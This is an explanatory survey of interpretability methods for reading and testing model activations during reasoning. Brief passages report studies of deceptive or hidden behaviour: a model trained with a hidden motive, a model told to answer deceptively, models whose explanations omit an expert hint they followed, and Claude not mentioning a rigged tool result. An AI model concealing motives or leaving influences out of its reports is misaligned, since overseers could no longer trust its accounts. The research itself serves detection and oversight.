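*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) separates two kinds of difficulty that probes can detect before a model starts writing. One probe predicted how hard people find a question, scoring 0.83 to 0.87 across the models and settings tested, where 1 is perfect. Another predicted how often the model would succeed, and scored only 0.40 to 0.64. For gpt-oss, the second probe got worse as reasoning effort increased, as one would expect if success depends more on what happens during a long chain of thought than on the question.

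Researchers have to compare right and wrong answers to the same question to rule out difficulty as the explanation. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that most published successes of correctness probes lack this control. In one study with this control, some effects were as small as d = 0.13, meaning the average scores of right and wrong answers differed by 0.13 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54.

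Activations can sometimes distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when difficulty is held constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies models that run the same layers several times before producing a token. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness that already used difficulty, length and token confidence. But they could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain because it was the same for both.

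What remains could be a check, or it could be confidence from some other source. A model that has checked its work ought to be more confident afterward, but a model can also be confident because each line of its solution looks like the lines that usually follow. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* cites an earlier finding that, after researchers contaminated the preceding text, correctness probes tracked whether the reasoning was coherent instead of whether it was right. A probe like that would give a high score to a fluent derivation of 112.

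Zhang and colleagues showed that correctness can be partly decoded from activations, but not how the information got there. They found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on long chains of thought. That training may have taught models something about judging their answers, but it could also have taught them to write in a way that makes doubt easier to detect.

### The geometry of reasoning steps

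Other work from 2026 tracks how activations change over a whole solution. A chain of thought can be pictured as a path through a space with thousands of dimensions, where each token's activation is a point. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, April) reported that mathematical solutions pass through distinct regions of this space in order, with first steps in one region and second steps in another. The regions are easier to separate in deeper layers. They already exist in models without reasoning training. Such training mainly speeds up the path's approach to the region associated with finishing.

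Right and wrong solutions followed similar paths at first and separated late, which let Sun and colleagues predict the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The late separation is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because a problem's difficulty is fixed from the start. But the same pattern would also appear if a model made a mistake halfway and then continued with less certainty, without ever comparing its answer with anything.

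Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, looked at what kind of step a model was taking. They had GPT-5 label each passage of written reasoning with one of eight operations, including recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages. For each operation, the researchers found the direction from the average activation of all other passages to the average for that operation, and scored new passages by how far their activations lay along it.

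In Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used activations identified the operations with an average AUROC of 0.937. A classifier that used only the words reached 0.849, and one that used only a passage's position in the solution reached 0.718. The activations therefore contained information about the operations that the words did not, although the words alone were highly informative. When the researchers restricted the test to passages with words typical of a different operation, the AUROC was still 0.919. The same word also had different activations in different operations. The researchers also repeated the procedure with random labels as a control.

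The labels describe what the text appears to be doing, so the directions may not correspond to the computation that produced it. Jeong and colleagues found that the pattern weakened but persisted when the reasoning contained factual errors. A passage can lie far along the "arithmetic" direction even when its arithmetic is wrong. The eight operations they studied also don't include checking. The only one from "looking back", the last of their four stages, is stating the final answer.

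### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what its designer thought to look for, whereas the logit lens needs no labels or training. A model normally uses its final matrix after the last layer to score possible next tokens. The logit lens applies that matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. For example, one could apply it after each of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers on the prompt "17 × 6 =". If "102" first became the top token at layer 25, that would suggest the model had arrived at the product by then.

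The method makes sense because each layer adds to the same stream, so an early version of the stream may already point toward the eventual output. But earlier layers may store information in a form that the final matrix isn't suited to, so a variant called the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Both versions produce a list of tokens. The list can show that a model is moving toward an output such as "102" or "wrong", but no single token expresses a relation such as "the proposed answer is ten too large".

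Sparse autoencoders are a way to find a larger set of concepts. They address superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A common version has two steps. The encoder converts an activation h into strengths for a large number of learned features, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ), and reconstruction = constant + sum over features i of fᵢ × dᵢ

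ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty makes the autoencoder use only a few features for each activation.

Measuring an activation along each concept's direction and then applying ReLU can undo superposition, as in the toy case with two neurons and three concepts whose directions lie 120° apart. If only concept A is present, with strength 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the method finds the right concepts but at half their strength. If all three are present with strength 1, they cancel out and every measurement is 0. The method therefore relies on only a few concepts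 being active at once.

A trained autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate each feature most and guess what they have in common. For example, if a feature seems to respond to numbers ending in 91, its activity suggests that the model is representing such a number, but the label could be wrong. A concept may also have no feature at all if the training data contained too few examples of it.

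### Activation Oracles

Language models can also describe activations in sentences. In December 2025 Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. Using it takes three steps:

1. Run the target on a text and save its activations, usually from a middle layer.
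2. Give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, add the saved activation to the oracle's own, and let the oracle write its answer.

The method rescales the saved activation v to the length of the oracle's activation h, then adds the two. The new value is h + |h| × v/|v|.

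Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's instructions, such as whether it was playing a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle received some activations and had to predict up to 20 tokens from before or after them.

The most interesting tests concerned information that did not appear in the text. In one, researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people. Oracles for open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about a person, such as their favorite food, from activations on a sentence that gave only the person's name. An oracle for Claude Haiku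 3.5 answered 35%. Those facts were in the target's weights, so the oracle couldn't have gotten them just by recovering the text.

The oracles were also wrong most of the time on both tests. Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracles often guess incorrectly and are not trained to express uncertainty. In a summary of the work, Anthropic adds that oracles may be "too expressive". For example, a target might have noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and an oracle could draw that conclusion itself and attribute it to the target.

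The evidence so far is discouraging for questions about reasoning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (2026) tested a published oracle for Qwen3-32B and found that 49.4% of its answers on reasoning problems were vague or generic. When Qwen3-32B had to answer arithmetic problems immediately, the oracle gave numbers such as 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers note that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's candidates. The activations may also not have contained the answer yet.

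They suspected that oracles mostly reconstruct the nearby text, a problem called text inversion. More than half of the training consisted of predicting nearby tokens, which probably makes an oracle good at this. To test this, they collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared both in solutions to problems with complete information and in solutions to problems with a missing fact. The words in each pair were the same, but the target's activations were different. The oracle gave the same verdict for both in 53 of the 54 pairs.

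In another test, a model verified that 17 × 23 = 391. The original text used the algebra (20 − 3)(20 + 3) = 400 − 9. The researchers replaced this with a check of the last digit and asked the oracle about the words that followed, which were identical in both versions. The oracle's answer correctly changed from algebra to digits, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the words it was asked about. Oracles did have some success, such as detecting that the researchers had pushed a model toward pirate talk before this showed in its writing.

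The general check is to give a language model the text without the activations and see whether it does as well as the method that reads them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this for earlier methods and found that on some tasks the activations added nothing. Later, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trained its oracles on text that the target model itself had written and on activations from several layers, which modestly reduced false and vague answers.

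### Natural Language Autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the full contents of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) instead trains two models to convert an activation to text and back. The first, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

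The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0. The reconstructor learns by reducing the error directly, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

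A description can score well without being readable. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore start by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it reads a passage. A penalty during reinforcement learning then keeps the text close to ordinary language. The FVE is 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of reinforcement learning.

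Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, as measured by questions with known answers, such as a user's occupation. The gains were sometimes small; for Claude Opus 4.6, the score on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so they probably don't hide a code in their wording. The researchers also had AI agents look for a hidden motive that had been trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without the tool. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for one of the model's odd habits, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for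 the motive behind those habits.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. While Claude was writing a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (2026) reports that for Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, but claims about specific names only 28% and claims about other details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur at several tokens, because repeated claims are more often true.

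A false description can still lead to a good reconstruction, because the two models train together and can learn any consistent code. If the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every activation about cats, the reconstructor could learn to turn "dog" into an activation about cats, and the error would be small. Paraphrasing the description wouldn't reveal the problem either, because "hound" would work as well as "dog".

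*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another on summaries that Claude wrote under instructions to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, but 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text were wrong. Few of the ordinary autoencoder's claims were true either, and reinforcement learning lowered that share from 21% to 7.6%. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

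Part of the explanation is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the score. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, training removed it within 100 iterations, so the procedure discards material that takes up space without helping. Falsehoods survive if they help the reconstructor or don't make its task harder. The experiment used a small, old model and limited data, and larger models may do better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) have asked researchers for tests that are harder to game.

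A high FVE is also weak evidence that a description includes any particular piece of information. If the value 102 accounted for 1% of the variance in a model's activations, a description that left it out could still reach an FVE of 0.99. And since the reconstructor is a version of the target, it could recreate much of the activation from a description that repeated enough of the text, even if the description left out what the target had worked out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit this by keeping descriptions shorter than the texts, but they still find whole sentences copied from the input.

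These tools are more convincing when another method agrees with them. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running some code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that value. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence an output, supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while Claude read the problem.

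Claude had apparently derived a result independently of the proposed one, which is the first condition for analytic verification. The descriptions mentioned an error only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Claude may have compared 491 with 492 and rejected the tool's result, or its own answer may have influenced the output more than the tool's did, without any comparison.

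## Changing activations to test whether information is used

When Claude reported 491 even though its code tool had returned 492, descriptions of its activations did not show whether it had compared the two numbers. A more direct test is to change an activation and see whether the answer changes. If Claude relied on a stored 491, replacing that value with 493 should change its answer. Experiments like this can show that a model uses a piece of information, which reading activations alone cannot do.

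### Ablation, steering and activation patching

Ablation removes part of a computation. A researcher can set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or remove a single direction from the residual stream. In the last case, with h for the activation and v for a direction of length 1:

ablated h = h − (h · v) × v

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, so the ablated activation is (0, 4). Later layers then receive nothing along v. If the model's answers get much worse, but removing a random direction does little harm, the model probably needs the information along v.

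Steering adds a vector instead:

steered h = h + α × v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Researchers often find v by averaging the activations for each of two groups of texts and subtracting one average from the other. If true statements average (2, 5) and false ones (1, 2), then v = (1, 3). Adding v while the model reads a false statement should make it more likely to call the statement true, if later layers use this direction.

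Activation patching copies activations from one run to another. Suppose a model accepts "17 × 6 = 102" and rejects "17 × 6 = 112". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "17 × 6 = 102" and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "17 × 6 = 112".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "17 × 6 = 112" again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the clean one from the same layer and position.

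The researcher gives each run a score, for example the model's score for the token "correct" minus its score for "wrong", and computes:

normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean, corrupted and patched runs score 3, −1 and 2, the effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch restored three-quarters of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it did as much as changing the prompt. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which ones carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Some large effects are trivial. For example, these prompts differ only in the proposed answer, so patching that position before the first layer always gives 1, which shows only that the output depends on the answer.

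### Testing whether a model follows a stated algorithm

A large patching effect shows that an activation matters, but not what the model does with it. For example, when Brauer and colleagues transplanted activations at filler dots, the answer often changed but rarely became the donor problem's answer. To show that a model implements a particular algorithm, researchers must write down the algorithm's intermediate values, find where the model stores them, and check that swapping a value changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the theory behind it is called causal abstraction.

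Take an algorithm that multiplies the two factors, stores the product, and accepts the equation if the product equals the proposed answer. It makes these predictions:

| Equation the model judges | Equation that supplies the stored product | Product inserted | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 112 | 16 × 7 = 118 | 112 | accept |
| 17 × 6 = 112 | 13 × 9 = 111 | 117 | reject |
| 17 × 6 = 102 | 16 × 7 = 118 | 112 | reject |
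| 17 × 6 = 102 | 34 × 3 = 109 | 102 | accept |

The first row is the most informative. Both of its equations are wrong, so the model should reject each one on its own, but it should accept after the swap. A patch that only carried over a verdict could not cause this change. The second row detects patches that make the model accept anything. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which the model must combine the transplanted value with "its own untouched remainder" as the value's meaning predicts. The same rule should also hold for different items and at different depths.

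Passing this test would show that the verdict depends on comparing a stored product with the proposed answer. It would not show how the model got the product, because a model that recalled 102 from memory would also pass. To test for multiplication, a researcher would have to swap an earlier value, such as the 42 in 60 + 42. Replacing it with 52 should change the stored product to 112 and make the model accept the wrong equation.

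### Valid arguments and plausible conclusions

Logic offers a good test of whether models substitute plausibility for verification, because an argument can be valid even if its conclusion is absurd. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied this in ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. (The study appeared in the Findings of ACL, a conference publication, in July 2026.) They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked the models whether each was valid. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world. These are examples of the four types, with the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on each type:

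| Argument | Valid | Plausible conclusion | Accuracy when answering at once | Accuracy with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | yes | yes | 100% | 98.7% |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | yes | no | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | no | yes | 67.5% | 86.7% |
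| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | no | no | 98.0% | 100% |

The researchers measure the bias with a number called the content effect. When Qwen2.5-32B answered at once, a plausible conclusion raised its accuracy on valid arguments by 39.1 points, and an implausible one raised its accuracy on invalid arguments by 30.5 points. The content effect is the average of these two gains, 0.348. A model that judged only by plausibility would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. The ten models scored between 0.063 and 0.418 when they answered at once, and between −0.006 and 0.147 with a chain of thought.

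To see how the models represent validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the verdict. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They found a plausibility direction in the same way, using single statements the model called true or false. They then tried to reverse each verdict by adding the vector when the model had said "invalid" and subtracting it when it had said "valid". This reversed almost every verdict in late layers but almost none in early layers.

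The validity and plausibility directions were also similar. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, their cosine similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.64, an angle of 50° to 60°. For comparison, the researchers found directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. The cosine similarity between these directions and the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

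Steering with one concept changed judgments of the other. In nine of the ten models, steering across the two tasks reversed more than three-quarters of the verdicts in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half. Models and prompts with more similar directions also tended to show more bias. Across 57 combinations, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

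Finally, the researchers tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it to the model's activations while it judged validity. At layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made nearly as many mistakes, but they depended much less on plausibility. The researchers chose the layer by its results, so the improvement looks somewhat better than it would on fresh data.

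Models often mistake plausibility for validity when they answer immediately, and the steering results are evidence that this mistake has a cause inside the model. But a model that judged only plausibility would have gotten every example in the middle two rows wrong, and Qwen2.5-32B got 61% and 68% of them right. It must have used something about the form of the arguments, though it may not have derived its answers. For example, no syllogism with two negative premises is valid, and a model that had learned this rule could reject the third example without a derivation.

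With a chain of thought, most of the bias disappeared but the directions stayed about as similar as before, so their similarity does not fully explain the bias either. Perhaps both directions mostly represent a general judgment that something is right, which both tasks need, and the bias affects how the model reaches that judgment. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave the question open and suggest tracking both concepts throughout the written reasoning.

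### Information that is readable but not used

The syllogism study found its directions from the models' own verdicts, so it is not surprising that those directions controlled the verdicts. Directions that predict the *correct* answer may behave differently. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a study by Sudheendra and Srivastava in which probes distinguished valid from invalid arguments almost perfectly, even where the model's answers were close to chance. Steering along the probe's direction had only weak effects, which were not specific to that direction. Models may therefore carry information about validity that they do not use.

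Several other studies from 2026 distinguish information that can be decoded from a model from information the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. A probe could partly predict the number of open brackets, with a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probe used did not reduce the transformers' accuracy. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random attention link.

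Patching showed the same mechanism. Clean activations restored none of the model's performance when taken from before the second layer's attention, and all of it when taken from after. However, the model still appears to make some use of depth, since Sharma and colleagues also found that the depth directions help determine where the attention head attends. Ablating information after a model has used it may have no effect, so a null result at one point in the network does not rule out that the model uses the information at another.

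In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe had therefore picked up some information that the model used, but also much that had little influence on its answers.

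Testing a model at several points in training is another way to separate information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. From step 1,000 onward, probes could read the target information in every model with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The largest model's answers took much longer to reflect it, reaching an AUROC of 0.91 only at the last point, step 143,000. Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. Of the five clear effects, four were harmful and occurred within the first 2,000 steps.

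Xun describes this as information becoming readable before it becomes causal, but in most of the models it never clearly became causal. The test may also have been too insensitive to detect an effect. The largest change was 0.016, smaller than the typical effect of a random direction in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033).

Some decodable information affects behavior. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered six models along directions that predicted whether an answer was correct, and the effect exceeded that of control directions by at least four percentage points in every model. Steering can also work when decoding fails. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work by Nadaf in which, for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, vectors steered the model's output even though a probe and two versions of the logit lens had failed to decode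 the answer. Failing to decode information from a model's activations therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

### How interventions mislead

An intervention can produce activations that never occur in normal use. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with conflicting instructions. Automatic checks gave one setting a score of 0.276, although 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Ablation carries a similar risk. If a component's output is always between 5 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never normally receive, and the resulting damage may be weak evidence about the component's usual role.

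Patching can create an unnatural mixture of activations, even though each comes from a real run. Eftekharizadeh cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a few directions can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. A toy model with two coordinates shows how. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for correct equations and −1 for incorrect ones, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate controls the verdict, but is 0 for both kinds of equation. A correct equation has the activation (1, 0) and an incorrect one (−1, 0). Patching the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the incorrect equation into the correct one gives (0, −1). The verdict changes because the patch altered the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the equations in normal runs.

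Backup components create the opposite problem. If two components both write 102 to the residual stream and later layers need only one copy, disabling either component leaves the answer unchanged. Similarly, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding one direction reliably changed the language models wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the information about language. The paper concludes from this that the direction is one part of a broader representation.

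Steering may change a model's behavior without working through the intended concept. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B with the sparse-autoencoder features for those concepts. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, and the vectors that changed behavior most were nearly perpendicular to the matching features. This mismatch may partly reflect poor features, but it also means that a change in behavior does not confirm that a vector represents the concept it is labeled with.

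*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for such mismatches. The researchers argue that many directions labeled "correctness" or "safety" track the probability the model assigns to an answer. In Gemma-3-4B, they built a vector to favor correct answers to questions about social bias and safety, but it favored whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. Probes they trained only to rank wrong answers by probability could also pick out correct answers, presumably because models usually assign correct answers a higher probability.

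Yu and colleagues did not test logical validity. Strengthening the model's existing preference cannot explain the syllogism results, because adding the vector changed "invalid" to "valid" and subtracting the same vector did the reverse. But the work by Yu and colleagues raises a concern for studies of answer-checking, since a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may represent how likely an answer seems rather than the result of a check.

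An intervention can also fail because of how it was done. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer became steerable after small changes in which tokens and layers the researchers used to find the steering vectors. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) handles this problem well. Before interpreting its steering results, it tested whether steering at the answer's position could change the answer at all. Steering changed none of the 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model used the decoded information.

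### Does interpretability need behavior?

Some philosophers think problems like these call for a different starting point. In May 2026, Friedman and Duede argued in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are "too fragile to reap the results we need." They criticize research that attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. Such research typically lists features of beliefs, such as being mostly accurate and guiding action, and then looks for an internal state that has them.

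Friedman and Duede object that several states can fit the list. A probe trained to detect truth might detect what experts widely believe, because the two agree on almost every training example. Or the model might accept a claim for some practical purpose without believing it, as a defense lawyer may treat a client as innocent during a trial. Unlike belief, acceptance depends on what is at stake as well as on evidence, so telling them apart requires observing the model in many situations. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They want researchers to begin with behavior across varied prompts, conversations and tools, and to use tests that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. They accept that internal methods can contribute, but don't think these methods should be the main source of answers.

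The objection applies to more than beliefs and desires. The syllogism study used only ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Its validity direction may play no part in how the same models judge a legal argument or a proof, and more interventions on the same syllogisms would not show whether it does.

The best reply is that behavior often fits two internal explanations equally well. Eftekharizadeh gives the example of a model whose answer depends on a hint that its later explanation leaves out. The process that writes the explanation may never use the hint, or it may use the hint without mentioning it. The text is the same in both cases, so observing more text of this kind will not show which is true. Similarly, a model that rejects every wrong product may multiply or look the answers up. Interventions also measure behavior, because they test for changes in what the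 model says. The objection is therefore most damaging to probes that researchers never follow up with an intervention. It is a good reason to repeat interventions in more varied settings, but not to replace them with observation alone.

### What would falsify a mechanistic claim

A test that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail is just as useful inside a model. In September 2026 Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard for such tests. For every result that seems to show that a model uses some variable, researchers should run a control that is as similar as possible but contains no information about the variable's value. Only the difference counts as evidence:

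specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

This extends the idea behind control tasks for probes to interventions. Eftekharizadeh applies it to three common kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Another explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of an effect | They matter for producing any fluent text | Other components of the same kind and general importance |
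| Activations patched in from another run change the output | Any foreign activation would do so | Activations from a run in which the variable has a different value |
| Editing a direction that predicts the variable changes the output | The fitting method tends to find influential directions | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

In the experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's choice.

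Each kind of evidence failed a control. Patching activations from the original answer into the explanation had an effect of 0.194, but patching activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option had nearly the same effect, 0.189. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95, and removing it affected the output more than removing a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, and the standard required a share reliably below 50%. The effect was also only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the expert's choice.

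A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests. Eftekharizadeh then measured how much each intervention had changed the activations. The real edit was about 3 times as large as one control edit and 12 times as large as the other, which could explain its larger effect. Vectors of equal length can produce edits of different sizes because an edit's size also depends on how far the activation already lies along the vector.

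Under this standard, failing a control means only that the experiment has not established the claim. The model might still use the variable at another position, in several places at once, or in a form that a single direction cannot capture. The syllogism study would also need further controls, because Bertolazzi and colleagues used unrelated concepts to judge how similar their two directions were, but not to measure how many verdicts an unrelated vector of the same size would reverse.

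For arithmetic, the standard lets researchers say in advance what would count against a claim. One such claim is that a model rejects "17 × 6 = 112" by comparing 112 with a stored 102. The evidence for it would fail if replacing the 102 with 117 made the model accept the equation as readily as replacing it with 112, or if a direction fitted to scrambled products reversed as many verdicts as one fitted to the correct products.

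## Tracing a computation from input to output

Replacing a stored 102 with another number can show that a model's verdict depends on that number, but not how the model produced the 102 or turned a comparison into a verdict. To find that out, researchers have to follow the computation through many components in sequence. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behavior on a task.

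### Finding and scoring a circuit

A common way to find a circuit starts with pairs of prompts such as "17 × 6 = 102" and "17 × 6 = 112". Researchers patch one component or connection at a time, keep those with a large effect on the verdict, and discard the rest. They then run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, for example by fixing it at its average over many prompts, and measure how much of the behavior survives:

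circuit faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full model − ablated)

Here "ablated" is the score when the circuit is ablated too. Suppose the score measures how strongly the model prefers "wrong" to "correct" for the second prompt. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. This measure is unrelated to the faithfulness of a chain of thought. The whole model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a circuit's faithfulness means little unless the circuit's size is also reported.

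A circuit can score 1 and still leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the 102, and the circuit includes only one of them. Removing that head lowers the circuit's score from 4 to 0 but doesn't change the full model's score, because the other head still supplies the 102. To test for *completeness*, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. They can test only a sample of the possible removals, since a circuit with 30 components has over a billion subsets.

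Neither score shows what the components do. A single attention head or feed-forward network can contribute to arithmetic in one text and to rhyme in another, so a list of important components is still hard to interpret.

### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to trace a model's computation through smaller, more readable parts. They replace the model's feed-forward networks with sparse features and map how those features influence one another on a single prompt. They call this map an attribution graph.

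The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder receives the input to a feed-forward network and predicts its output, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output there and at every later layer:

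predicted output at layer L = sum over features i from layers up to L of aᵢ × dᵢ(L)

The number aᵢ is the feature's strength, and dᵢ(L) is the vector it contributes at layer L. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes using many features. The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at a typical token.

A model with these replacements only approximates the original. For a research model with 18 layers, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest ones.

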